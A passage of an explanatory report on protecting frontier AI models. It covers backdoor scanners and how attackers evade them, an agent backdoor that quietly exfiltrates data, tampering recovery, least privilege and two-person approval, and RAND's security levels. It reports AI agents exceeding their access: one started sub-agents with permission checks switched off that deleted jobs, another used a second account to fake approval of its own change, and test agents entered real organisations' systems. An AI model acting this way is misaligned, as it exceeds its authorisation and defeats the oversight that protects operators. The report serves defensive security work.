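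The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when their input contained a particular year. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers with fixed wording and acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches, which would make it harder to find.

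Some backdoors respond to a subject or tone instead of a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. They also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of the memorisation that the scanner relies on. Their own method trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then searches for other prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked prompts close to the trigger well above chance across several kinds of hidden behaviour. However, they deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers in the test set. A real investigator would need a test set broad enough to contain such prompts by luck.

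A third approach compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original, without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this method to identify part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original, which a developer doesn't have if the model was poisoned from the start of training.

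Khilar cites a conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme, that analysing weights for backdoors works much less well on large, complex models. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient examination. These proofs rule out a scanner that works in every case, though they don't cover everything an attacker could do by poisoning data.

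Developers may be able to detect or remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity could almost perfectly recognise when test models were about to misbehave. It also reports that a specialised form of training removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training, which earlier studies had found unreliable. In both cases, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

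Scanning is therefore worth doing, and a positive result is strong evidence of a problem. But passing a scan is only weak evidence that a frontier model is safe, because the published tests used much smaller models and the best attackers will have read those tests. It makes more sense to put most effort into controlling data and recording provenance, where ordinary security methods work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise calls for protecting integrity from development to deployment.

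### Models with public weights

People who use published weights need to know they have the original file, because anyone can add a backdoor to a copy and upload it under a similar name.

*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates what such a copy might do by fine-tuning an agent, a model that can operate other software, on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the poisoned half, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra request that sent data out. The trained agent gives the user the same answer whether or not it has sent the data, so reading the answers would not reveal the theft, but a log of every request the agent makes to other software could.

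The original developer's signature lets users reject an altered copy presented as the original. It doesn't help with the many honest adaptations that other people publish, since these also differ from the original. For those, users have to decide whether they trust the person who signed the adaptation. They should also scan the files, because some model formats can contain program code as well as weights, and a signature doesn't make that code safe.

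### Recovering from tampering

The developer first has to shut the intruder out. Staff should remove every account, application, login device, recovery address and key that the intruder added, all at nearly the same time, because the intruder could use any that remain to recreate the rest. NIST warns that someone removed from a group may keep access to a file until they next open it, so staff should also end active sessions and running jobs.

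The protected logs should then show when the tampering began. Staff can use provenance records to find every model built with the affected data, code or machines. Without such records, they would have to suspect every model the company had trained since the intrusion.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends backups that let a developer quickly restore its models after tampering. The backup has to be older than the tampering, because automatic backups copy altered files too. If a training run saves a checkpoint every four hours and staff discover an intrusion after three weeks, they can't trust the last 126 checkpoints. A developer that deletes most checkpoints to reduce the risk of theft should therefore keep a few, perhaps one a week, in encrypted storage that the training system can't change. It should record their hashes in the protected log and practise restoring them.

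If poisoned data entered at the start of training, there may be no clean checkpoint. The developer can try to remove the backdoor, but Google warns that this might require retraining the whole model.

If the intruder could have used a signing key, the developer has to revoke it and tell users to reject its signatures. Users would then also reject good models signed with that key, so staff should check those models against hashes recorded before the intrusion and sign them again with a new key. Sigstore records each signature and its time in a public log, which helps users tell signatures made before the theft from later ones.

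## How can people and AI agents be kept from gaining privileges they were not given?

The intruder in the billing engineer example gained privileges by altering a list of administrators. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in a program, use permissions that were too broad from the start, steal an administrator's login, or send a request through a service that other services trust. AI agents make all of these attacks harder to prevent because they act through accounts, as employees do, but in far larger numbers.

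### Routes to higher privilege

Many programs have more rights than the people who use them. A cluster's job scheduler may have access to every team's files because it starts jobs for all of them. If a flaw lets a researcher run commands inside the scheduler, those commands have the scheduler's rights. The researcher's account hasn't changed, so the list of permissions still looks correct.

SI-2 (flaw remediation) in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it chooses. That period now has to be short. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and confirmation that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A developer that patches once a month would be exposed for most of the month, so it also needs a way to cut off an affected machine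 before a patch is ready. Running each job in its own virtual machine helps in the meantime, because an attacker who takes over one job needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the others.

Overly broad default permissions give people privileges without any attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody had decided to give outside contractors this privilege, but the setting also applied to those who gave feedback on Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges without the filters. The setting also stopped flagged requests from being recorded, which helps explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic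 later searched the transcripts. Excluding conversations from its own teams and deliberate testing, 62 were flagged, and its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them.

An attacker who steals an administrator's login gets that account's privileges. Hardware security keys, small devices that sign each login, prevent many such thefts because a fake login page can't reuse the signature. They don't stop malicious software from taking a session token after the login.

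Privileges gained through a chain of trusted services are harder to see. Suppose the storage system accepts any request from the job scheduler, and the scheduler accepts any request from a web tool in which researchers write code. An attacker who controls the web tool can request a checkpoint through the scheduler, and the storage system will send it even though the attacker has no permission to read it. Security engineers call a service misused in this way a confused deputy. To prevent this, each service should prove its identity to the next and pass on the identity of the person who made the original request. The storage system can then check whether that person may read the checkpoint. IA-9 (service identification and authentication) covers the proof of identity, but none of the SP 800-53 baselines includes it.

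### Less access, for less time

AC-6 (least privilege) reduces what an attacker gains by any of these routes. A developer can remove any permissions that an account has not used in the past three months. Limited access helped in March 2026, when an attacker stole an API key from a cloud server belonging to a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models (METR, 2026). The researcher had no access to METR's most sensitive data or credentials, and the key was for an account that could use only public models. As far as METR knows, the attackers in this and related incidents reached no sensitive data, though they could in principle have accessed some sensitive model outputs.

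AC-5 (separation of duties) divides a process among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. The engineer who writes the software that loads weights should not also approve its release, and whoever grants access should not be the only person who reviews the record of grants.

Temporary access extends least privilege by limiting how long people hold a permission. Many administrators have standing access, permission that is always on. With temporary access, they request permission for a task and lose it when the time is up. Someone who needs to read weights for two hours twice a week would have access for 4 of the week's 168 hours, or about 2%. An attacker who steals the login at any other time gets an ordinary account and has to request access to the weights, which leaves a record. But an attacker who can stay on the administrator's laptop unnoticed can wait for the next approved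 session.

A refinement of AC-2 in the moderate and high baselines makes temporary accounts expire automatically. It doesn't cover administrators' permanent accounts, so developers have to set their own rules for those. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to reauthenticate every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations.

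CM-7 (least functionality) requires an organisation to switch off features that a system doesn't need. A refinement in the moderate and high baselines adds an allow-list of programs and blocks all others, so an intruder can't start a tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system. Anthropic lists this control too. An allow-list suits inference servers, which may run the same few programs for weeks. On a research cluster, the list has to include Python, which researchers use for most of their experiments, and Python will run any script it is given. The list therefore does little there unless it also covers scripts, which researchers change all day.

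### Two people for operations on weights

Some people need to copy or decrypt weights. Dual authorisation (AC-3(2) in SP 800-53) prevents any of them from doing it alone. The developer decides which operations need two people. Good candidates are copying weights to a new location, letting another account read them, approving software that may receive the decryption key, and sending a model to a partner.

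The second person should understand the request well enough to refuse it and have no stake in granting it. A colleague on the same project understands the request but is under the same deadline, and so has a stake in granting it. A security officer is more independent but may not know whether an experiment needs the full weights. For research requests, a trained colleague from another team is a reasonable compromise, while a security officer could approve requests to send anything outside the company. A subordinate of the requester is a poor choice, because it is difficult to refuse a boss.

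Software can enforce the rule as follows:

1. An engineer submits a request that names the checkpoint, the operation, the destination and the duration, and signs it with a hardware security key.
2. The approver sees these details on their own device and signs the same request.
3. The service that controls the weights confirms that both signatures are valid, cover the same request and belong to two different authorised people.
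4. The service issues a credential that permits only this operation and expires at the stated time.

This works only if the engineer's account has no other way to read the file. If it does, an attacker can skip the procedure. Changes to the list of approvers also need two people, since otherwise one administrator could add an account and use it as the second approver.

A developer can also build the rule into the encryption. The developer generates a random string R as long as the key K and combines the two with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. One person holds R and another holds K ⊕ R. Neither share reveals anything about the key on its own, but together they restore it, because R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K. Other schemes restore the key from any two of five shares, so work can continue when one person is away. The shares should be combined inside a hardware security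 module, because the complete key exists wherever they are combined.

Two employees who collude can defeat any of these arrangements. A requester who may choose among 50 approvers needs only one accomplice, but if the system picks the approver at random, that accomplice gets the request only one time in 50. The developer then has to watch for withdrawn and repeated requests, because a requester could keep trying until the accomplice is picked. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

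An attacker who controls two accounts can use one to approve changes made with the other. The commentary on Anthropic's report describes a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent used a second account to make its own change to an open-source project look approved. Giving each approver a hardware key in person makes this harder, because software can't press a button on a physical device.

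Approvers probably fail more often by approving requests out of habit than by colluding. Someone who sees 40 legitimate requests a day soon stops reading them. The security team can measure this by occasionally submitting a request that should be refused, such as one to copy weights to an unfamiliar address, and counting how many approvers refuse it.

The burden on researchers depends on how often they need approval. If 100 researchers each read weights twice a day and every request takes five minutes to check, approvers would spend nearly 17 hours a day on them. Experiments would also stall whenever no approver was available. A developer can avoid most of this by putting a copy-resistant interface in front of the weights and requiring dual authorisation only for the few operations that move weights or change who can read them. attacksurfaceai argues that companies should survey staff before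 tightening controls, because proposals that ignore the burden on staff lead to inaction.

In an emergency, an engineer on duty at night should be able to shut down a server or block an account alone, with an automatic alert to the security team. This exception should not extend to copying or decrypting weights, since an attacker could invent an emergency.

### The contractors who obtained an API key

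Anthropic's August report also disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used its models outside their assigned work. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key that gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

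That April, Bloomberg had reported unauthorised access to the same model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises the story. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group that gained access showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The table compares the two accounts.

| | Anthropic's August report | Bloomberg's April report |
|---|---|---|
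| People | A few contractors at data-labelling companies | Members of a private Discord channel, one of whom worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models |
| Means of access | API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform | The member's credentials, plus information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training company |
| Models | Several, including Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview and, according to Bloomberg's source, other unreleased models |
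| Duration | Several weeks, including about two with Mythos Preview | Regular use from the day Anthropic announced the model |
| Limits | No weights, customer data or core networks reached | No sign of access beyond the contractor's environment |

The disclosure and Bloomberg's story probably describe the same event, though this is unconfirmed. The month, the model and the route through a contractor all match, and a reporter's enquiry could have been the outside tip. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* also mentions the misuse of API keys. However, the accounts differ on the contractors' work and how they got in, and neither The Next Web nor the security blogger's commentary connects the disclosure to Bloomberg's story.

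In either case, the people involved used the model without obtaining its weights. Their access still mattered because Mythos Preview was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' use, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi thinks distillation would have been the more worrying use of the access. attacksurfaceai calls the April event a breach of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic says it occurred in a supplier's environment.

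The 90-minute response was fast, but the route had been open for weeks and Anthropic's own monitoring didn't find it. Least privilege would have reduced the damage. A key for a labelling platform could have been limited to the models that the contractors were labelling, to requests from the platform's servers, and to a few hours at a time.

### AI agents as account holders

An agent needs an account to act on a computer system, and it often uses someone else's. A coding agent that an engineer starts on a laptop may use the engineer's session, keys and files, and so inherit every permission the engineer has accumulated. Other agents run under a service account that several teams share. An agent can also start further agents, which may inherit its permissions.

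AI agents can have extensive permissions. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It reasons that better models and safeguards make a failure less likely, while the possible damage grows as Claude gets more access.

Anthropic's August report describes a failure involving inherited permissions. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, so staff found out from the missing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own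 jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

A safer rule is to give an agent only the permissions that appear on all of three lists:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ permissions allowed for this type of agent ∩ permissions needed for the task

Suppose a researcher may read 40 checkpoints and cancel any job on the cluster, and asks an agent to plot how one training run is progressing. The agent needs to read one log file, so that should be its only permission. Any agent it starts should get the same permissions or fewer. SP 800-53 has a refinement of AC-6 that stops software from running with more rights than its user, but none of the baselines includes it, and it wouldn't narrow the permissions to the task.

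Even under this rule, an agent with access to a secret may misuse permissions it properly holds if it also reads web pages or emails that contain hidden instructions. An agent that may read a restricted folder could also save a file from it to a shared disk, where another agent without that permission can open it. A developer therefore has to control which disks and channels agents share, as well as what each agent may read.

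Agents also need their own identities. If an agent works under an engineer's name, the logs attribute its actions to the engineer, and the security team can't stop the agent without locking out the engineer. A separate identity lets the team apply stricter rules to the agent and revoke only its access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, advises companies to check whether they can tell an agent's actions from its user's. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for AWS's customers, recommends listing all agent identities before an incident, along with service accounts, API keys and the delegation tokens that let one service act for another.

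Access rules designed for people are hard to apply to AI agents. A company gives each employee an account and reviews it every few months, but it may start thousands of agents in a day, many of which finish within minutes. An account manager can't read a notice about each one. Employees also tend to leave most of their permissions unused, while an agent stuck on a task may try every permission it has. Reviewing what agents did is just as hard. At Anthropic, AI control researchers read about 50 agent records a week by hand, after automated monitors and filters have selected the most concerning ones.

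The practical approach is for people to approve types of agent, each with fixed permissions, and for software to issue each agent a credential that expires when its task ends. Staff then review a few dozen types instead of a hundred thousand accounts. A mistake in a type affects every agent of that type, so changes to types should require dual authorisation.

Separation of duties also becomes harder when AI models both write and review code. According to The Next Web, Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. thezvi notes that a Claude model also reviews code changes, and infers that humans no longer do most of the internal review. An author and a reviewer that run on similar models may share blind spots, so they offer less protection than two people would, even with separate accounts. For operations on weights, both approvers should be human.

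In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested for hacking skills had gained access they were not given. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations and that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Under Shostack's definition, these incidents were elevation of privilege, although no human attacker was involved.

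A person could also use an agent's privileges. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious employee could direct a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights. If the model had permissions the employee lacked, it would be a confused deputy, like the job scheduler.

### Anthropic's hardening effort

Anthropic had begun tightening access before these incidents. In early April 2026, its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort began because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, new infrastructure was appearing quickly, and the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access and monitoring methods.

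Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes it harder to exploit a chain of trusted services. It also retired shared internal services and old configurations, further restricted the isolated environments where its workloads run, and blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default.

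The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The scale of the effort suggests that a lot of access had accumulated, but Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts lost standing access or how many kept it, so outsiders can't judge how far the reduction went. The company acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It has since asked partners who test models with reduced safeguards to keep API keys outside the test environment, check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and monitor agents in real time. It is also building controls to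 stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for computer security. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It tells them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

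The agencies start with least privilege, meaning that an agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools it needs. Where possible, developers should run agents on infrastructure that they discard after the task, so that an agent can't leave itself a way back in. They should limit communication between agents to intended channels and route any network access through a monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of approved destinations. The agencies call for particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

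Agents should also receive instructions that state the scope and limits of their task, since an agent can't follow limits it hasn't been given. But instructions don't enforce those limits, so developers should set permissions that hold even if an agent ignores its instructions.

The guidance covers incidents in which agents act without instruction. If an attacker planted an instruction, for instance in a document the agent read, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps investigators but makes little difference to access controls, which block an agent that lacks permission in both cases.

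According to National Law Review, the agencies advise that after an incident, developers revoke any credentials the agent accessed and confirm that permission restrictions work before restarting. They also suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of Mitiga, which sells security services, objects that the guidance tells developers to monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identity. The article recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential and watching what each identity does in the systems it uses. The guidance does cover least privilege and credentials elsewhere, but the objection about monitoring is fair. An agent that uses a valid credential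 for the wrong purpose may look normal on the network, and the system it enters keeps a log that the agent doesn't write.

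## How much protection is enough, and against which attackers?

Narrow permissions, two-person approval and caps on outbound traffic all make theft harder, but they also take up some of researchers' time. How many of these measures a developer needs depends on who might attack it. Multifactor authentication stops many amateurs, but an intelligence service can bribe an administrator to log in on its behalf.

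### Why general frameworks leave the attacker open

NIST sets its security baselines by how much harm a breach could cause, so a system rated high gets the same baseline controls whether its owner expects a lone hacker or a foreign state. The Cybersecurity Framework leaves even more open because it lets organizations choose their own goals.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that introduced the Security Levels, general frameworks have moved away from predefined levels so that organisations can fit security to their needs. But two organisations can then follow the same framework and reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but it is a problem when a theft could harm the public, because outsiders can't tell what a company means when it calls its weights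 secure.

The US government had already tried to link controls to threats. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, describes a project from 2019 and 2020 in its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*. The project scored SP 800-53 controls by how well they protect against, detect and respond to common attacks. Such scores help an agency decide what to fix first, but not whether it has done enough to stop a particular attacker.

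### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. With their help, it divided attacks into five "operational capacity categories".

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
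| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for insiders, existing access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
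| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that top states care about most |

The classes describe the effort behind an operation, so the same group can appear in more than one. An experienced hacker who sends the same malicious email to a million addresses is making an OC1 attempt.

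Insiders fit the scale awkwardly because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but may already have access to the weights. RAND put both in OC3 because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the two defences share only some measures.

The budgets also understate what states can do. Finding a way to break into a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already knows one can reuse it at little extra cost.

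### What each class can do

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Experts then estimated each class's chance of success with each vector, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. For some vectors, the chance rises sharply from one class to the next:

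| Attack vector | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

A developer can largely ignore bribery only if individual hackers are its sole concern, because organised crime may use it. Screening job applicants for links to foreign intelligence services becomes important against the next, more capable class of attacker. A network without outside connections would probably withstand an ordinary state operation, but not one that is a top priority for the state.

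Other vectors are open to almost everyone. Even amateurs have a 40–60% chance of succeeding with social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and crime syndicates have a chance of more than 80%. A developer therefore needs the basic protections whichever attackers it wants to stop.

The estimates are not forecasts for a well-defended company, and each covers only one operation. An attacker who makes five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

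The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. RAND suspects it may have underestimated states, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The scores for weaker attackers are probably out of date too. In 2024, RAND gave OC2 attackers a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and crime syndicates (OC3) a 60–80% chance. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a Google report from May 2026 on criminals who were preparing a mass attack with such a flaw, almost certainly with AI assistance. RAND measured attackers by headcount and budget, and AI lets a small team do work that once needed a larger one. A developer should therefore assume that some OC2 attackers can now do what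 RAND expected of OC3.

### The five security levels

Each security level matches one class of attacker. For each level, RAND described a benchmark, the minimum set of measures it thinks would meet that level's goal. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The third column below counts the attack vectors RAND scored at 2 or higher for the matching class, which means at least about a 20% chance of success.

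| Level | Definition | Feasible vectors | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs | 10 | Multifactor authentication, basic security training |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most opportunistic professionals | 15 | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders | 29 | Copy-resistant interfaces, insider threat programme |
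| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies | 37 | Confidential computing, limits on output enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 38 | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

The largest increase comes between SL2 and SL3, where 14 more vectors become feasible. SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice applied without gaps, and it does not cover insiders. At SL3, a developer has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so RAND asks for two independent layers of security, rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

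Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer could have excellent software security and still lose its weights through a bribed administrator or an unguarded backup. RAND therefore generally advises developers to complete one security level before investing in the next, but to start early on measures that take years to implement.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about caps on outbound traffic, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The SL1 to SL3 benchmarks are therefore much better supported than those for SL4 and SL5.

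### What the three threats leave out

A team that plans only for information disclosure, tampering and elevation of privilege will miss many of RAND's attack vectors. The table sorts the nine categories by the threat each fits best.

| RAND's category | Closest threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the primary security system | Information disclosure | The attacker finds an unprotected copy or a wrong setting |
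| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Information disclosure | Includes wiretaps and reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Running unauthorised code | Elevation of privilege | The attacker's commands run with rights that nobody gave them |
| Compromising existing credentials | Elevation of privilege, after spoofing | The attacker starts from a stolen login and expands its access |
| Undermining the access control system | Elevation of privilege, or tampering | A flaw lets the attacker in, or someone has planted a backdoor |
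| AI-specific vectors | All three | Extracting a model is disclosure, altering machine learning software is tampering, and a prompt that runs code is elevation |
| Unauthorised physical access | None | The attacker walks in, or breaks in |
| Human intelligence | None | The attacker bribes, blackmails or recruits someone |
| Supply chain attacks | None | The attack starts at another company |

STRIDE classifies what happens to a system, whereas physical access, human intelligence and supply chain attacks are ways of reaching it. All three can lead to information disclosure, tampering or elevation of privilege. For example, a burglar who removes a disk causes information disclosure, and a hacker who alters a supplier's software commits tampering. But a team that looks for threats by diagramming how data moves through its own product has no reason to include the night guard, the recruitment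 office or the air-conditioning contractor, so it can miss attacks that come through them.

These three categories contain 15 of the 38 vectors, and they matter more as the attacker gets stronger. Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states. (RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) Six of the nine involve physical access or human intelligence, such as getting past a building's access controls or putting pressure on the whole organisation, so planning by STRIDE alone works worst against states.

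RAND's list covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and leaves out poisoned training data. A developer could meet SL3 and still release a model with a backdoor, so developers have to plan separately for most tampering.

### The control set for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls are adapted from SP 800-53, whereas RAND's 2024 benchmarks used its own categories. A developer that already works with SP 800-53 can now compare its controls with RAND's and concentrate on the differences.

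The set addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. Only 29 vectors scored above 1 for OC3 in 2024, so RAND must have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off.

RAND lists fewer security measures than NIST's moderate or high baseline. The totals don't show which set would protect weights better, because NIST's baselines also serve other purposes, such as keeping a system running after a flood.

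RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them over six to twelve months. That is five to ten controls a week for a company starting from nothing, though a large developer will already have many of them. Some controls take an afternoon to configure, but moving hundreds of researchers to a copy-resistant interface means rebuilding their tools, which is more likely to determine how long the programme takes.

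An earlier RAND estimate is a reason to be cautious about the schedule. In a May 2024 press release, RAND (2024) listed seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and programmes against insider threats. None was widely implemented at the time, but RAND considered all of them feasible within a year. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

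### A yardstick that RAND did not intend as a standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. The levels have still become a common reference point. Rinberg and colleagues presented their check on model outputs as a way to move from SL3 to SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues named their draft standard after SL5.

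Developers also use RAND's security levels, though not always in the same sense. Google DeepMind's framework matches dangerous capabilities to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" and other levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this wording and calls the qualifier vague. Google DeepMind explains that the phrase refers to RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in the benchmarks.

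A company that claims to meet SL3 may therefore mean that it has installed certain controls, or that it believes it could stop a crime syndicate. An assessor can check the controls against a list. The ability to stop the syndicate is what matters to the public, and showing it requires evidence from realistic attacks. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes such tests, run by an elite outside team that has access to the design and code and also acts as an insider.

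### Why know-how is harder to isolate than a file

Attackers can steal the knowledge of how to make a model's weights even if the weights themselves are protected. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They estimate that such insights have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. Their framework, based on work with 20 experts, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker.

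Unlike a weight file, an insight may exist at once in source code, a design document, a slide for managers and the memories of 30 engineers, so deleting one copy leaves the others. Many engineers also need to know a technique to use it, whereas a researcher can run a model without being able to copy its weights.

Caps on outbound traffic don't help either, because a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

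Six of the 44 vectors are new, and most of these involve watching or talking to people. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former staff. Even amateurs could feasibly exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees. The experts worried most about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who reveal something by accident.

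The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing projects so that few people know a complete method. It must cover software too, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another. At ISL3, a developer formally classifies its information and separates its networks. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to conflict with productivity more than the corresponding levels for weights.

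A developer doesn't need the same security level for its weights and its insights. Stolen weights work immediately, while stolen insights are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. That person, however, can apply them to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Protecting insights more than weights would make less sense, since weights can reveal some of the insights behind them.

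### The costs and benefits of stronger protection

The main drawback of security is that it slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would have this effect. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impossible. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting staff access. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that these steps could slow model development.

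In simple terms, a measure is worth its cost C if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

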